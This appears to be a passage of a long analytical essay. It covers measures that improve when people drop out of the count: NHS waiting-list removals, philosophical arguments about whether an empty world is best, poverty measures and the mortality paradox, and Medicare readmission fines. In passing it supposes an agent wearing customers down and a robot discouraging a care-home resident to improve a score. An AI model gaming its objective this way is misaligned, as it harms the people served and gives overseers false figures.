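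In another written answer, *NHS*, Smyth (2026) states that 21.8 million pathways left the list in 2025-26, of which 3.18 million (14.6 percent) were unreported removals. Without these removals, the list would have grown. Watson and Fisher found that hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals in May 2025.

But that doesn't show that removals caused the improvement, because patients have always been removed from the list. A fairer test is whether removals increased. Dunford (2026) compared the Labour government's first 18 months with the Conservative government's last 18 months in *Nearly one-fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour*, an analysis for Sky News. Unreported removals rose from 4.3 million to 4.6 million. Dunford attributes 17 percent of the list's change in direction to this rise and 83 percent to more clinical activity. He calculates that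 if removals had stayed at their earlier level, the list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of 330,000.

These two results probably divide the same number of extra removals by different totals, which would explain why they seem to conflict. The second implies that extra removals account for two-thirds of the net fall, since the difference between 330,000 and 110,000 is 220,000. The same 220,000 is 17 percent of about 1.3 million, which is probably the total number of extra pathways that left the list for any reason. Most of those would only have offset the growth in new referrals.

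The government's own figures fit this reading. Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists* reports that, over a year, hospitals completed 55,000 more pathways a month, while removals through validation rose by 13,500 a month. The rise in removals is about a fifth of the combined increase.

Whether validation explains a fall in the waiting list also depends on the month. On its blog, the waiting-list analysis company Gooroo attributes the falls of April and May 2025 to a major validation exercise. *The Times* also blamed validation for a fall of some 86,000 in November 2025, but the evidence for that month favours the government. Unreported removals were not especially high, and Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall* finds no clear sign that validation was the cause.

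March 2026 looks different. The NHS met the government's interim target for that month, with 65.3 percent of pathways on the list waiting no more than 18 weeks against a target of 65 percent. The *Health Service Journal*'s *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* reports that experts attributed most of the month's improvement to a record spike in unreported removals. Newswav's *Government hits key NHS target to cut waiting times for patients* reports that these rose from 14.7 percent of all removals in February to 17.1 percent in March. In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Waiting Lists* (2026), an opposition MP put the number at 350,000, up 100,000 from the month before.

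A percentage target behaves like the average in the care home. Removing someone improves the figure if they have waited more than 18 weeks and worsens it otherwise. With 7.11 million pathways on the list, roughly 33,000 more long waits would have been enough to miss the target. But the 100,000 extra removals probably included some shorter waits, and removing those worked against the target. The target would have been missed without the extra removals only if more than about 56 percent of them were long waits. The published data don't show how many were, or how many of those patients still needed treatment.

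A list can also shrink because fewer people join it. The *Further Faster 20* scheme sent teams of clinicians to 20 hospital organisations to help cut waiting times. Their lists fell faster than others, but the Health Foundation, a think tank, found no evidence that the scheme was responsible. Healthcare Management's *Think tank* reports that the main reason was a lower rate of referrals rather than a higher rate of completed pathways. Unreported removals also rose by 26.9 percent at these organisations and fell by 3.5 percent elsewhere.

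### The government's reply, and what the data cannot show

Ministers say that removals are routine and legitimate and, correctly, that they make up a smaller share than before the pandemic. NHS England puts the share at 17 percent before the pandemic and 14 percent since 2021, although the health department has given a pre-pandemic figure of 19 to 20 percent. The average number has also fallen, from 281,000 a month before the pandemic to 265,000 in 2025-26, but that is higher than Watson and Fisher's average of 245,000 for the two years to March 2025. Unreported removals therefore rose during the year in which the list fell fastest.

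NHS England has some evidence that most unreported removals are harmless. By linking records, it found that at least 73 percent of them in 2025 involved some outpatient or inpatient activity, compared with at least 87 percent of completed pathways. The true figures are probably higher, because the analysis left out scans and other diagnostic tests. Where hospitals gave a reason, 49 percent of unreported removals happened because the patient had started treatment, compared with 50 percent of completed pathways. However, hospitals gave a reason for only 113,000 records, about one in 28. Nuffield Trust's *Consistent improvement needed after mixed progress during NHS ‘sprint’* calls the breakdown a step towards transparency but notes that it rests on a snapshot of some patients.

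The same figures undermine another government claim, that more than 85 percent of removals result from direct care. That percentage is the share of removals that were completed pathways, and a pathway can be completed without treatment if the patient declines it, the doctor decides against it, or the patient dies while waiting. Some of these patients did see a specialist, which is a form of care, but only about half of completed pathways ended because treatment had started.

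Smyth reports 77,874 removals in 2025 because the patient had died before treatment. These were well under 1 percent of all removals, and many of the patients will have died of something unrelated to the condition they were waiting to have treated.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* (2026) concluded in March that the waiting-list figures still meet official standards, but asked for greater clarity about unreported removals. NHS England has since added unreported removals to its published tables. In a letter that summer, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) wrote that the statistics still do not clearly separate patients who were treated from patients who left the list without treatment, and do not show who later rejoined it.

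That second gap matters because the list has been growing again. It rose to 7.22 million in April, according to Healthcare Management's *Waiting list progress stalls in April*, and stood at 7.37 million in August, according to Turner (2026), *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million*. The list could have grown because hospitals removed many people by mistake in March and some later returned, or because GPs referred more patients. The published totals don't show which happened. NHS England's *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics* announced a study of the reasons for unreported removals, planned for the summer and autumn of 2026.

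### Asking a random sample of everyone served

The most direct remedy is to take a random sample of everyone who asked for help and find out what happened to them. People who gave up or left the list are as likely to be sampled as anyone else, so giving up or leaving no longer improves the score. In the customer-service example, this survey would show that the agent helped 40 percent of customers both before and after it began wearing people down.

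The sample does not need to be large. If 1,000 sampled customers all answer, the result is usually within about three percentage points of the truth, however many customers the business has. Phoning 1,000 patients chosen at random from the unreported removals would give a good estimate of how many patients in that group still need care, which none of the published waiting-list figures can provide.

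People who have given up on an organisation may also ignore its survey, however. Suppose only 300 of the 1,000 reply, and 240 of them, or 80 percent, say they got help. If none of the 700 who didn't reply got help, the true rate in the sample is 24 percent, and if all of them did, it is 94 percent. Surveyors can narrow this range by choosing some of the people who didn't reply and trying much harder to reach them. An organisation could also count every missing reply as a failure, which would give it a reason to chase replies.

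A survey of people currently on a hospital's list would miss everyone the hospital had removed. The Office for National Statistics instead publishes data on what people report about NHS care. Briah reports in *16% of patients on NHS waiting list more than 12 months* that 46 percent of those waiting in November and December 2025 rated the experience as poor. If surveyors find people without using hospital lists, they can include someone who believes she is still waiting after the hospital has removed her. They would have to check her records, though, to learn whether the removal was a mistake.

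Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, moved towards this kind of measure in 2020. Its earlier scheme rewarded water companies partly for receiving fewer complaints and fewer calls about problems. The replacement relies on two satisfaction surveys, one of customers who have recently contacted their company and one of randomly chosen customers, who may never have complained. The method suits water well because households cannot switch supplier, so a sample of current customers leaves out few of the people a company has served badly. A hospital would have to sample from everyone doctors had referred to it and decide how to score patients who died before they could be surveyed.

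## Is a world without needs because it is without people really worse?

An empty world is worse than ours only if something besides unmet need matters. In the examples so far, the fault has looked like a counting error, since a hospital or a robot can score well when the people it failed drop out of the figures. But someone who thinks morality is only about reducing need could reply that the figures are right: a world where nobody lacks anything is the best possible result, even if that is because nobody is left. Most philosophers who discuss this reject the conclusion, though they disagree about which step in the argument is wrong, and several of their corrections lead to a similar conclusion.

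### The world-destruction argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Only unmet need matters, and less of it is always better.
2. People who do not exist have no unmet needs.
3. Someone could remove everyone painlessly.
4. So removing everyone would be best.

It also assumes that people would have at least some unmet need if they lived on, which is hard to deny.

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that ethics should demand the elimination of suffering instead of the promotion of happiness. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If reducing suffering is all that matters, the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought that using it would plainly be wicked.

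He also applied the theory to single murders. It implies that a painless killing would benefit the victim, and that even a painful one might, because the toothache and illness a person would otherwise suffer usually outweigh the brief pain of being stabbed. The victim's friends should be glad instead of mourning, and the state could prevent general panic by licensing the killings.

Popper's principles included tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, as well as reducing suffering. A ruler who kills everyone is arguably both intolerant and a tyrant. Smart answered that tyranny is bad largely because it leads to misery in the long run, which cannot happen if everybody is dead.

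In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) traces the objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it against his own theory in 1955. Knutsson calls it the most common argument against negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should only minimise suffering.

### Do satisfied lives have value of their own?

The simplest correction is to reject the first premise and count the good in people's lives as well as the bad. Traditional utilitarianism does this by adding up happiness and subtracting suffering. Suppose each of the ten residents in the care home has eight units of enjoyment a day and one unit of unmet need. The home scores 70, and an empty one scores zero. Someone who thinks suffering matters more than happiness can give it extra weight, and the occupied home still scores higher as long as one unit of suffering counts for less than eight units of enjoyment.

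Knutsson defends the premise by denying that anything is positively good for people. When he examines his own experiences, including major accomplishments, he finds relief and the absence of trouble but nothing he would rate above neutral. He accepts that other people describe their lives differently, and concludes that the disagreement is about how to classify experiences and may be impossible to resolve further. The position is consistent, but it will persuade few people who believe they have had positively good experiences.

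Knutsson's main argument is that counting happiness creates a similar problem. Traditional utilitarianism would make it right to kill everyone if they could be replaced with slightly happier beings. For example, a care home could raise its happiness score from 70 to 71 by killing its residents and admitting ten slightly more cheerful people. According to Knutsson, the philosopher Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that this was one of two objections that had led many philosophers to reject the theory. The objection has hardly appeared in the academic literature since, although philosophers still regularly cite the corresponding argument against negative utilitarianism.

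Traditional utilitarians can answer that their theory recommends killing everyone only when this would produce more well-being than any alternative. Knutsson replies that negative utilitarianism also has exceptions, and that the traditional theory sometimes recommends a killing that the negative one forbids. Suppose someone could kill the ten residents and replace them with twenty people just like them. Total suffering would rise from 10 units to 20, so a negative utilitarian would object. But total well-being would rise from 70 to 140, so a traditional utilitarian would have to approve.

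Some utilitarians might also say that replacement would not be so terrible. Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of humanity giving way to wiser and happier successors, who might include blissful robots. Knutsson notes, though, that Tännsjö may have had a peaceful, gradual change in mind. Knutsson thinks killing is usually easier to justify when it prevents something terrible, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, than when it makes room for more happiness.

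Knutsson claims only that these killings give no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. That is plausible for an imaginary agent who can do anything, but less plausible for real agents, because many people and organisations could kill someone without being able to create a happier person. In that situation, only negative utilitarianism recommends killing a person whose life is good. Knutsson's comparison also gives no reason to accept either theory, so someone who finds both killings monstrous can reject both.

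### Does death frustrate a need?

The people the ruler would kill exist now, and most of them want to go on living. This makes the second premise less obvious than it seems, even though nobody can lack anything without existing. Suppose a woman in the care home wants to see her granddaughter graduate in June. If she dies painlessly in May, she will never feel disappointed, but she will not have got what she wanted. Whether her death adds to unmet need depends on whether her wish still counts after she dies.

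On one view, nothing can be bad for people unless it affects their experience. A painless and unexpected death then leaves no need unmet, so causing one could satisfy an objective of minimising unmet need. But the same view implies that a woman's family does her no harm by lying to her if she never finds out, or by ignoring her will after she dies. Many people would reject the view for that reason.

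If her wish still counts, killing her frustrates it. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, points out that death can then leave someone worse off by frustrating her preferences, violating her autonomy or ruining her life's projects. This is possible even on theories that treat the absence of bad things as the best anyone can have, which would then give the dead a bad score instead of a perfect one.

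How bad the score is depends on what people want. If someone wants to see June, dying in May frustrates that wish, but dying in July does not. But if she wants never to die, any death frustrates that wish, so killing her now only frustrates it sooner.

Counting the wishes of the dead may also fail to save anyone from Smart's ruler. Suppose that killing all eight billion people alive today would frustrate wishes worth 50 units per person, or 400 billion units in total, and that each future generation would contain eight billion people with ten units of unmet need each over a lifetime. Five such generations would add 400 billion units, so if humanity lasted any longer than that, killing everyone now would give the lower total. The frustrated wishes are counted only once, like the flat penalty for emptying the care home, whereas every new generation adds more unmet need.

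But a theory of this kind would favour a gentler method than the ruler's. If people stopped having children, there would be no future generations with needs, and nobody would have to die early. The main harm would be the frustration of those who wanted children.

Fehige's *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998) defends antifrustrationism, the view that a satisfied preference is as good as no preference at all, and a frustrated one is worse than either. Fehige summarises it as "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*). On this view, making someone thirsty and then giving her a glass of water does her no good compared with leaving her alone.

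Someone who doesn't yet exist might come to have satisfied preferences, frustrated ones, or none at all. Every real life includes some frustration, so if we consider only the possible child, never existing is the best realistic outcome. But the woman in the care home already has preferences, and killing her cannot make it true that she never wanted to see June. This is why antifrustrationism bears more directly on creating people than on killing them.

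A theory that simply minimised frustrated wishes could favour the death of someone with few present wishes and a hard life ahead, because death would prevent the wishes that person would have formed later, some of which would have gone unsatisfied.

The same reasoning applies to changing what people want. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers views that favour satisfying the preferences people already have but are neutral about creating new ones. On such views, manipulating someone's attitudes can be worse for her even if her new ones are satisfied. So if the robot discouraged a resident until she wanted only a bed and a window, she would still have a claim based on what she wanted before.

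### Practical reasons not to try

Smart assumed that the weapon would work. In practice, anyone who tried to kill everybody would probably fail and cause enormous suffering. Even success might not reduce suffering in the long run. Knutsson points out that if only humans died, there would be room for more wild animals and nobody left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, creatures that suffer might evolve again.

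People with unusual goals also have reasons to cooperate. They often achieve more by compromising with others than by fighting them, and few people would work with someone they suspected of wanting to kill everyone. Knutsson adds a more speculative argument, that a person's choice is evidence of what similar people elsewhere will choose. If so, someone who decides to override everyone else's wishes should expect others to override hers more often.

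These reasons depend on facts, and some of the facts may support the opposite conclusion. For example, if humans survive and settle other planets, they may spread suffering there. The reasons are also much weaker in small cases, since a robot deciding whether one resident should live has no need to consider the future of evolution.

Some utilitarians argue that people do the most good by following firm rules, such as never killing, instead of calculating the results each time. Knutsson finds this unsatisfactory for both traditional and negative utilitarians, because under either theory killing everyone would still be right whenever it had the best results, even if someone well trained to follow the rules would never do it. Either theory might also imply that some people, such as presidents, should be ready to break the rule when the stakes were high enough.

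### Rights, and a theory based on two needs

A right not to be killed doesn't depend on the results of the killing. Someone who believes in such a right can accept all three premises and agree that an empty world would be better, but still deny that the ruler may use the weapon. They reject the inference that an act is permissible because it would bring about the best outcome.

Suppose an asteroid is about to kill everyone painlessly in their sleep, and one person could deflect it. Letting it hit would not violate a right against killing, and would leave less unmet need than deflecting it. Unless people also have a right to be rescued, someone who accepts the first premise has a reason to let it hit. Most people who object to Smart's ruler would probably object to this too, so their objection cannot be only to the killing.

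*Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) sets out a need-based theory designed to avoid Smart's conclusion. The theory recognises two fundamental needs, not to suffer and to rule oneself, and treats frustrating one as just as bad as frustrating the other. Killing someone who wants to live frustrates her need to rule herself, even if it spares her pain.

Häyry also refuses to add the two kinds of frustration together. He asks a series of questions instead:

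- Does something increase or prolong the frustration of a person's fundamental needs?
- If so, can she make her own choices, and does she accept it? If she accepts it, nobody else has a duty to act.
- If she doesn't accept it, can she deal with it alone? If not, others have a provisional duty to help.
- Would helping frustrate someone else's fundamental needs? If so, the theory leaves the decision to a wider ethical inquiry.

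Häyry applies this to a "Big Red Button" that would make humanity disappear instantly. Going on living prolongs people's suffering, but humanity can choose to accept that, so nobody has a duty to press the button. People who disagree may decide only about their own lives. He also opposes wiping out other animals. They tend to avoid death, so he thinks we should allow that they may have a will to survive.

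Häyry avoids a duty to press the button, but his reasoning has a gap, because only people who exist can accept the suffering involved in going on living. Elsewhere, he counts the needs of possible children and concludes that people have a strong provisional duty not to have children. If those needs also count in the case of the button, pressing it would prevent them from being frustrated but violate the will of the living. The theory itself would then not rule out the killing, so the wider inquiry would have to, and Häyry deliberately does not specify the content of that inquiry.

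The protection also depends on whether someone can rule themselves. Häyry excludes embryos and fetuses because they are not self-sustaining and self-directing. By that test, it is unclear whether the theory protects a newborn baby or a care-home resident in a coma.

He also does not deny that a world without needs would be better. He thinks it would be rational for humanity to choose extinction if everyone agreed, although nobody would have a duty to. His theory rules out killing people to reach that outcome, but it largely keeps the ranking of outcomes that motivates the killing.

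### Minimising complaints instead of needs

Other philosophers compare a person's life with the life she could have had, instead of counting her unmet needs. If she is worse off than she could have been, she has a complaint, even if she never voices it. These philosophers mainly want to explain the procreation asymmetry, the common belief that creating a miserable person is wrong but declining to create a happy one is not. Their explanation is that the miserable person has a complaint, while someone who never exists cannot have one.

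These theories protect the living better than a plain deficit objective does. Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, gives the example of a child who drowns when someone could easily have saved her. Her death harms her because she would have been better off alive. The theories therefore still count people who die, and absence gets a perfect score only for people who never exist.

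In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham develops a version called the Harm Minimizing View. For each person in an outcome, he measures the gap between her well-being and the highest she could have had under any available option, counting non-existence as zero well-being. The right option is the one with the smallest total gap, and an outcome in which nobody exists has a total gap of zero.

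Meacham also matches different people across outcomes as if they were the same person, to explain why a 14-year-old girl should wait until she is older to have a child, although the later child would be a different person. Combined with the rule about gaps, this matching can lead to surprising results. Suppose a deity could create nobody, two people with well-being of 5 and 10, or two people with 6 and 9. All four lives would be good, but each pair includes someone one unit worse off than her counterpart in the other pair, so the deity must create nobody. Meacham accepts this result and thinks it seems wrong only because we assume that adding a third option should not change which of the others are acceptable.

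Critics object that such views would require humanity to stop having children, because some future people will be miserable and, on these views, the happiness of others cannot make up for it. Meacham replies that our reactions to this case are influenced by other concerns, such as the survival of the species. He also argues that a decision not to have a child affects other people's lives and may lead to just as much harm. He adds that parents cannot know how their child's life will go, and if we judge by expected well-being, a child who will probably have a good life may have no complaint.

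The point about side effects works for a single couple but not for a decision by everyone to stop having children, which would leave no future people to harm. Judging by expected well-being helps more, but we can be almost certain that some of the next eight billion people will be miserable, even if we can't predict which ones.

The philosopher Ross (2015), in *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, is the source of another difficulty, which Campbell illustrates with these options:

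| | Anne's well-being | Bob's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | Never exists |
| Option 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Option 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 |

Option 1 leaves Anne 9 units below her best possible life, option 2 leaves Bob 990 below his, and option 3 leaves Anne 2,010 below hers. A theory that minimises the total shortfall therefore requires option 1, although option 2 is better for Anne and gives Bob a good life. Bob's complaint about option 2 is that he could have had 1,000, and option 1 avoids this complaint because he never exists. Philosophers call this the problem of improvable-life avoidance, because the theory favours not creating good lives that could have been better.

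Joe Horton tried to solve the problem by counting only reasonable objections. Roughly, Bob can reasonably object to an option only if an alternative is better for him, produces more well-being overall and is not itself open to a reasonable objection. Option 3 produces less well-being than option 2, so Bob has no reasonable objection to option 2, and Horton's theory requires it. But Thornley, in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, shows that the problem returns with different numbers:

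| | Amy's well-being | Bobby's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | Never exists |
| Option 2 | 49 | 49 |
| Option 3 | Never exists | 100 |

Horton's theory permits options 1 and 3 but forbids option 2, because Bobby could have had 100. The theory therefore permits creating Amy alone with a life barely worth living, but forbids creating both Amy and Bobby with much better lives.

Thornley's other objection is to a theory by Abelard Podgorski, in which the well-being of new people can partly answer the complaints of others. Suppose the choice is between Amy alone with 100, and Amy with 0 and Bobby with 2. Podgorski's theory permits only the first, because Bobby's small benefit doesn't answer Amy's large complaint. Now add the option of creating Bobby alone with 1. In Podgorski's theory, one option rules out a second only if it defeats the second and everything the second defeats. Amy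 with 0 and Bobby with 2 defeats the new option, because Bobby would be slightly better off, but Amy alone with 100 does not. So adding the option of a slightly worse life for Bobby makes the theory permit leaving Amy with 0 instead of 100.

Campbell proves that difficulties of this kind affect every theory on which an option is permissible if it harms nobody. His proof uses a case like this one, in which *n* can be any number of people:

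| | Ella's well-being | Well-being of each of *n* others |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −9 | Never exist |
| Option 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 3 | −10 | 1,000 |

If only options 1 and 3 are available, option 1 harms nobody, since −9 is the best that Ella can have. Option 1 is therefore permissible, and option 3 is not compulsory. Adding option 2 should not make option 3 compulsory, because option 3 is the worst of the three for Ella. But with option 2 available, option 1 seems wrong, because it creates only misery when everyone could have a good life. Option 2 also seems wrong if *n* and the others' losses are large enough, because those others could each have had far more. If options 1 and 2 are both wrong, option 3 is compulsory, which contradicts the earlier conclusion.

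Any such theory must therefore do at least one of four things: permit a world of only miserable people when everyone could have had a good life, require a worse life for Ella to avoid giving her a bad one, permit unlimited losses for any number of people, or imply that sometimes every option is wrong.

Campbell thinks permitting unlimited losses is the least objectionable of these. A defender could say that Ella has absolute priority because she will exist whatever happens, while the others can hardly complain about being given good lives. But suppose that Josie, who will also exist whatever happens, has 101 units in one outcome while everyone else has 1, and that in another outcome they all have 99. Giving Josie absolute priority would rule out the equal outcome because she would have two units fewer, even though each of the others would have 98 more.

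Campbell thinks this casts doubt on the procreation asymmetry. Without the asymmetry, the fact that someone would have a good life could be a reason to create her, and an empty world could be worse because it contains no good lives.

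## Can a measure be repaired by counting people who have died or left?

Counting people who have died or left can eliminate the incentive to remove them, if their assigned score is bad enough. Economists have repaired poverty statistics this way, and health researchers have proposed a similar repair for hospital readmission rates. In both fields, the results depend heavily on the score chosen for people who have died or left.

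### The mortality paradox

Economists often measure poverty with a family of formulas published by James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke in 1984. If *z* is the poverty line, *y*ᵢ is the income of person *i* and *N* is the number of people alive, the Foster-Greer-Thorbecke (FGT) measure is

*P* = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ ((*z* − *y*ᵢ) ÷ *z*)^α, added up over everyone below the poverty line.

The number α sets how much the depth of poverty matters. When α is 0, each poor person adds 1 to the sum, so *P* is the share of people who are poor. When α is 1, each poor person adds the fraction of the poverty line that they lack. When α is 2, each adds the square of that fraction, which gives the poorest the most weight.

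Suppose the poverty line is $10 a day and four people in a group of ten live below it, on $9, $6, $4 and $2.

| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is alive | 40% | 19% | 11.7% |
| The person on $2 dies | 33% | 12% | 5.9% |
| The person on $9 dies | 33% | 20% | 12.9% |

Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, call it a glaring paradox that poverty falls when a poor person dies. They apply this to the whole FGT family, but the last row of the table shows an exception. Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016), in *FGT Old-Age Poverty Measures and the Mortality Paradox*, point out that when α is above 0, a death can raise or lower the measure, depending on how poor the person was compared with everyone else, as happened with the average in the care home. The paradox is worst for the poorest people, whose deaths improve the measure most.

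### Keeping the dead in the count

Kanbur and Mukherjee repair the measure by keeping people in the statistics after they die. To avoid counting medieval deaths towards poverty today, they propose a cutoff based on a normal lifespan of about 80 years, so today's figure covers everyone born in the last 80 years, dead or alive. They must also assign each dead person an income. In the simplest version, people's incomes never change, and one person with the same income replaces each person who dies. If the poor die at 40 and everyone else lives to 80, there is one dead person to count for each living poor person. The group of ten then has 8 poor people out of 14, and the poverty rate is 57 percent instead of 40.

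A measure can also assign the dead a lower income than they had when alive. Kanbur and Mukherjee show that if a dead person keeps her old income, her death leaves measured poverty unchanged, and if she is assigned less, her death increases it. In one of their examples, the normal lifespan is 100 years and the dead are assigned no income. In one population, 20 percent of people are poor and die at 50. In another, 15 percent are poor and die at 30. The first has more poor people, but the second scores slightly worse, at 10.5 percent compared with 10 percent.

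When α is 0, however, lowering a poor person's income does not change the measure. She already adds 1 to the count, and she still adds 1 after she dies. An optimiser using the repaired poverty rate would no longer gain from her death, but it would not lose either.

Lefèbvre and colleagues tried both kinds of assignment on 2007 data for people aged 60 and over in 11 European countries. They estimated how many more people would be alive if everyone survived as well as the richest people of the same sex in the same country. At 60, the poorest men in Estonia could expect to live another 11.7 years and the richest another 21.6, so the researchers added 0.85 missing men for each living man in the poorest group. They first assigned the missing people their past incomes. Then they assigned all of them an income so low that, they estimated, a person would be indifferent between living on it and dying.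 In Estonia this was about €55 a year.

| Poverty rate at 60 and over | Living people only | Missing people keep their past income | Missing people get the income equivalent to death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 24.5% | 26.2% | 38.5% |
| Estonian men | 15.8% | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| Estonian women | 29.2% | 31.0% | 37.4% |
| Portugal | 24.9% | 25.5% | 27.8% |
| Czech Republic | 5.5% | 5.7% | 19.0% |
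| Sweden | 10.2% | 10.4% | 14.3% |

Adding the missing people moves Estonia's poverty rate from below Portugal's to above it. Estonian men have a higher rate than women only when the missing people are assigned the lower income. Both adjusted columns add the same number of missing people, so they differ only because of the assigned income. For Estonia, the first adjustment adds 1.7 percentage points and the second adds 14, partly because the second counts every missing person as poor, including those who were comfortably off. The survival figures are also rough, because the researchers had to estimate them from data on education.

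Lefèbvre and colleagues also prove that no fixed rule for assigning incomes to the dead makes the measure neutral towards death in every case. The measure is neutral only if the dead are assigned, on average, the degree of poverty they would have had if they had lived. Assigning them their past income fails this test whenever they would have become richer or poorer. But Lefèbvre and colleagues don't insist on neutrality. The economist Amartya Sen argued that dying early is a serious deprivation in itself, and anyone who agrees will want deaths to make the figure worse.

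### Counting lost years instead of incomes

Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2021), in *Too Young to Die*, take Sen's view and do without the invented incomes. If two countries have the same number of early deaths and the same poverty among the living, they see no reason to call one of them more deprived because its dead would have been poor. They count years instead. A year that someone spends in poverty counts as 1, and a year that someone loses by dying before a chosen age counts as γ. The measure is

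(years in poverty + γ × years lost) ÷ (years lived + years lost).

They argue that γ should be at least 1. If it were lower, a policy that only kept a poor person alive for another year would make the figure worse. They add that very few young people in poverty would rather be dead.

For 113 low- and middle-income countries in 2015, with 50 as the chosen age and γ equal to 1, they count 703 million years of poverty and 402 million years lost to early death. The usual poverty rate is 11.7 percent and the combined rate is 17.2 percent. They describe this as an underestimate of at least 36 percent, meaning that early deaths make up 36 percent of the combined total of 1,105 million years. That total is 57 percent higher than the usual count. The share due to early deaths has risen from 27 percent in 1990 because poverty has fallen faster than early death.

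Counting people who have died can change whether a country appears to have made progress. Between 1990 and 2000, extreme poverty in Botswana fell from 33.6 to 29.5 percent, but life expectancy fell from 63.6 to 45.6 years as HIV spread. On the combined measure, Botswana made roughly no progress.

Averaging the published poverty and death rates gives a flawed measure, though it might seem simpler. Baland and colleagues show why with three imaginary societies of four people each. In every society, two of the four people are fine.

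| The other two people | Poor, as a share of the living | Dead, as a share of all four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both poor | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One poor, one dead | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Both dead | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The first death worsens the average, but the second improves it, and a society that has lost both of its poor members scores the same as one that has lost neither. This happens because the two rates have different denominators. An optimiser that started from the middle row could improve its score by letting the last poor person die. Adding a death rate to an objective therefore isn't enough if the other half of the objective still covers only the living.

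### Hospitals and the patients who cannot come back

Hospital readmission rates have a similar problem. In 2010 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, announced a programme to reduce readmissions. From October 2012 it fined hospitals that had more readmissions than expected within 30 days of discharge among patients treated for heart failure, heart attacks and pneumonia. A patient who dies can no longer be readmitted, and *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2019) lists this as a limitation of the measure. It also lists the fact that hospitals can treat returning patients in an emergency department or observation unit, which the programme does not count as a readmission.

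Glance, Li and Dick (2017) report in *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint* that a hospital could lose up to 3 percent of its Medicare payments, and that two-thirds of US hospitals were fined a total of $428 million in 2014-15.

The most worrying figures come from *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality*, which followed 115,245 heart-failure patients at 416 hospitals. The rates are adjusted for how ill the patients were.

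| | Before the programme | After fines began |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted within 30 days | 20.0% | 18.4% |
| Died within 30 days | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Readmitted within a year | 57.2% | 56.3% |
| Died within a year | 31.3% | 36.3% |

For every 1,000 patients, there were 16 fewer readmissions in the first month and 14 more deaths. The deaths probably don't explain most of the fall in readmissions. Even if half of those 14 people would otherwise have been readmitted, that would account for only 7 of the 16. The more serious possibility is that hospitals turned away people who needed to come back, and some of them died.

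### Did the fines cost lives?

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, looked for the same pattern in 8.3 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. Deaths within 30 days of discharge were already rising for heart failure, and rose faster after Medicare announced the programme. Deaths for pneumonia had been stable, but began to rise after the announcement. The increase was mainly among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were avoiding readmissions. IDSE's *CMS Incentivizes Bad Health Care* (2018) quotes Changyu Shen, one of the researchers, as saying that if the programme was responsible, it may have led to 10,000 extra deaths in five years.

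Other results in the same study make it less likely that the programme caused the rise in deaths. Deaths after heart attacks did not increase. When the researchers counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead of within 30 days of discharge, the start of the fines was not linked to an increase in deaths for any of the three conditions. Counting from admission includes people who die in hospital, so the count isn't affected if hospitals send dying patients home sooner.

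Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, conclude that there is no evidence of harm. They used much the same Medicare data but looked for a bend in the trend when the programme was announced or when the fines began. The trend in readmissions bent sharply downwards in 2010. Deaths after discharge for heart failure had been rising since 2007, and they found no significant bend in that trend at either date. Between 2006 and 2014 these deaths rose from 7.4 to 9.2 percent, while deaths in hospital fell from 4.3 to 3.5 percent, so part of the rise may reflect a change in where people died.

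The two studies disagree less about heart failure than their conclusions suggest. In Khera and colleagues' estimates, the monthly rise in deaths after discharge went from 0.004 to 0.010 percentage points after the announcement, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no change. The studies do conflict on pneumonia, where Khera and colleagues estimate that the rise stopped. The programme covered nearly every hospital in the country, so there was no good comparison group, and neither study can show what would have happened without it. Whether the fines killed anyone remains uncertain, but the measure had the flaw either way, because a death removed a possible readmission whatever the hospital intended.

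*Is mortality readmissions bias a concern for readmission rates*, which examined Medicare claims from July 2012 to June 2015, found little bias from leaving out patients who died. This is plausible for conditions in which most patients survive the month, but less so for pancreatic cancer. In *Measuring performance for end-of-life care*, Haneuse, Schrag and colleagues (2021) studied 17,685 patients with pancreatic cancer at 264 Californian hospitals and found that more than half died within 90 days of going home. After allowing for differences between patients, 69 hospitals did better than expected on readmissions but worse than expected on deaths, so a regulator who saw only the readmissions would have judged all 69 favourably.

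### Counting a death as a failure

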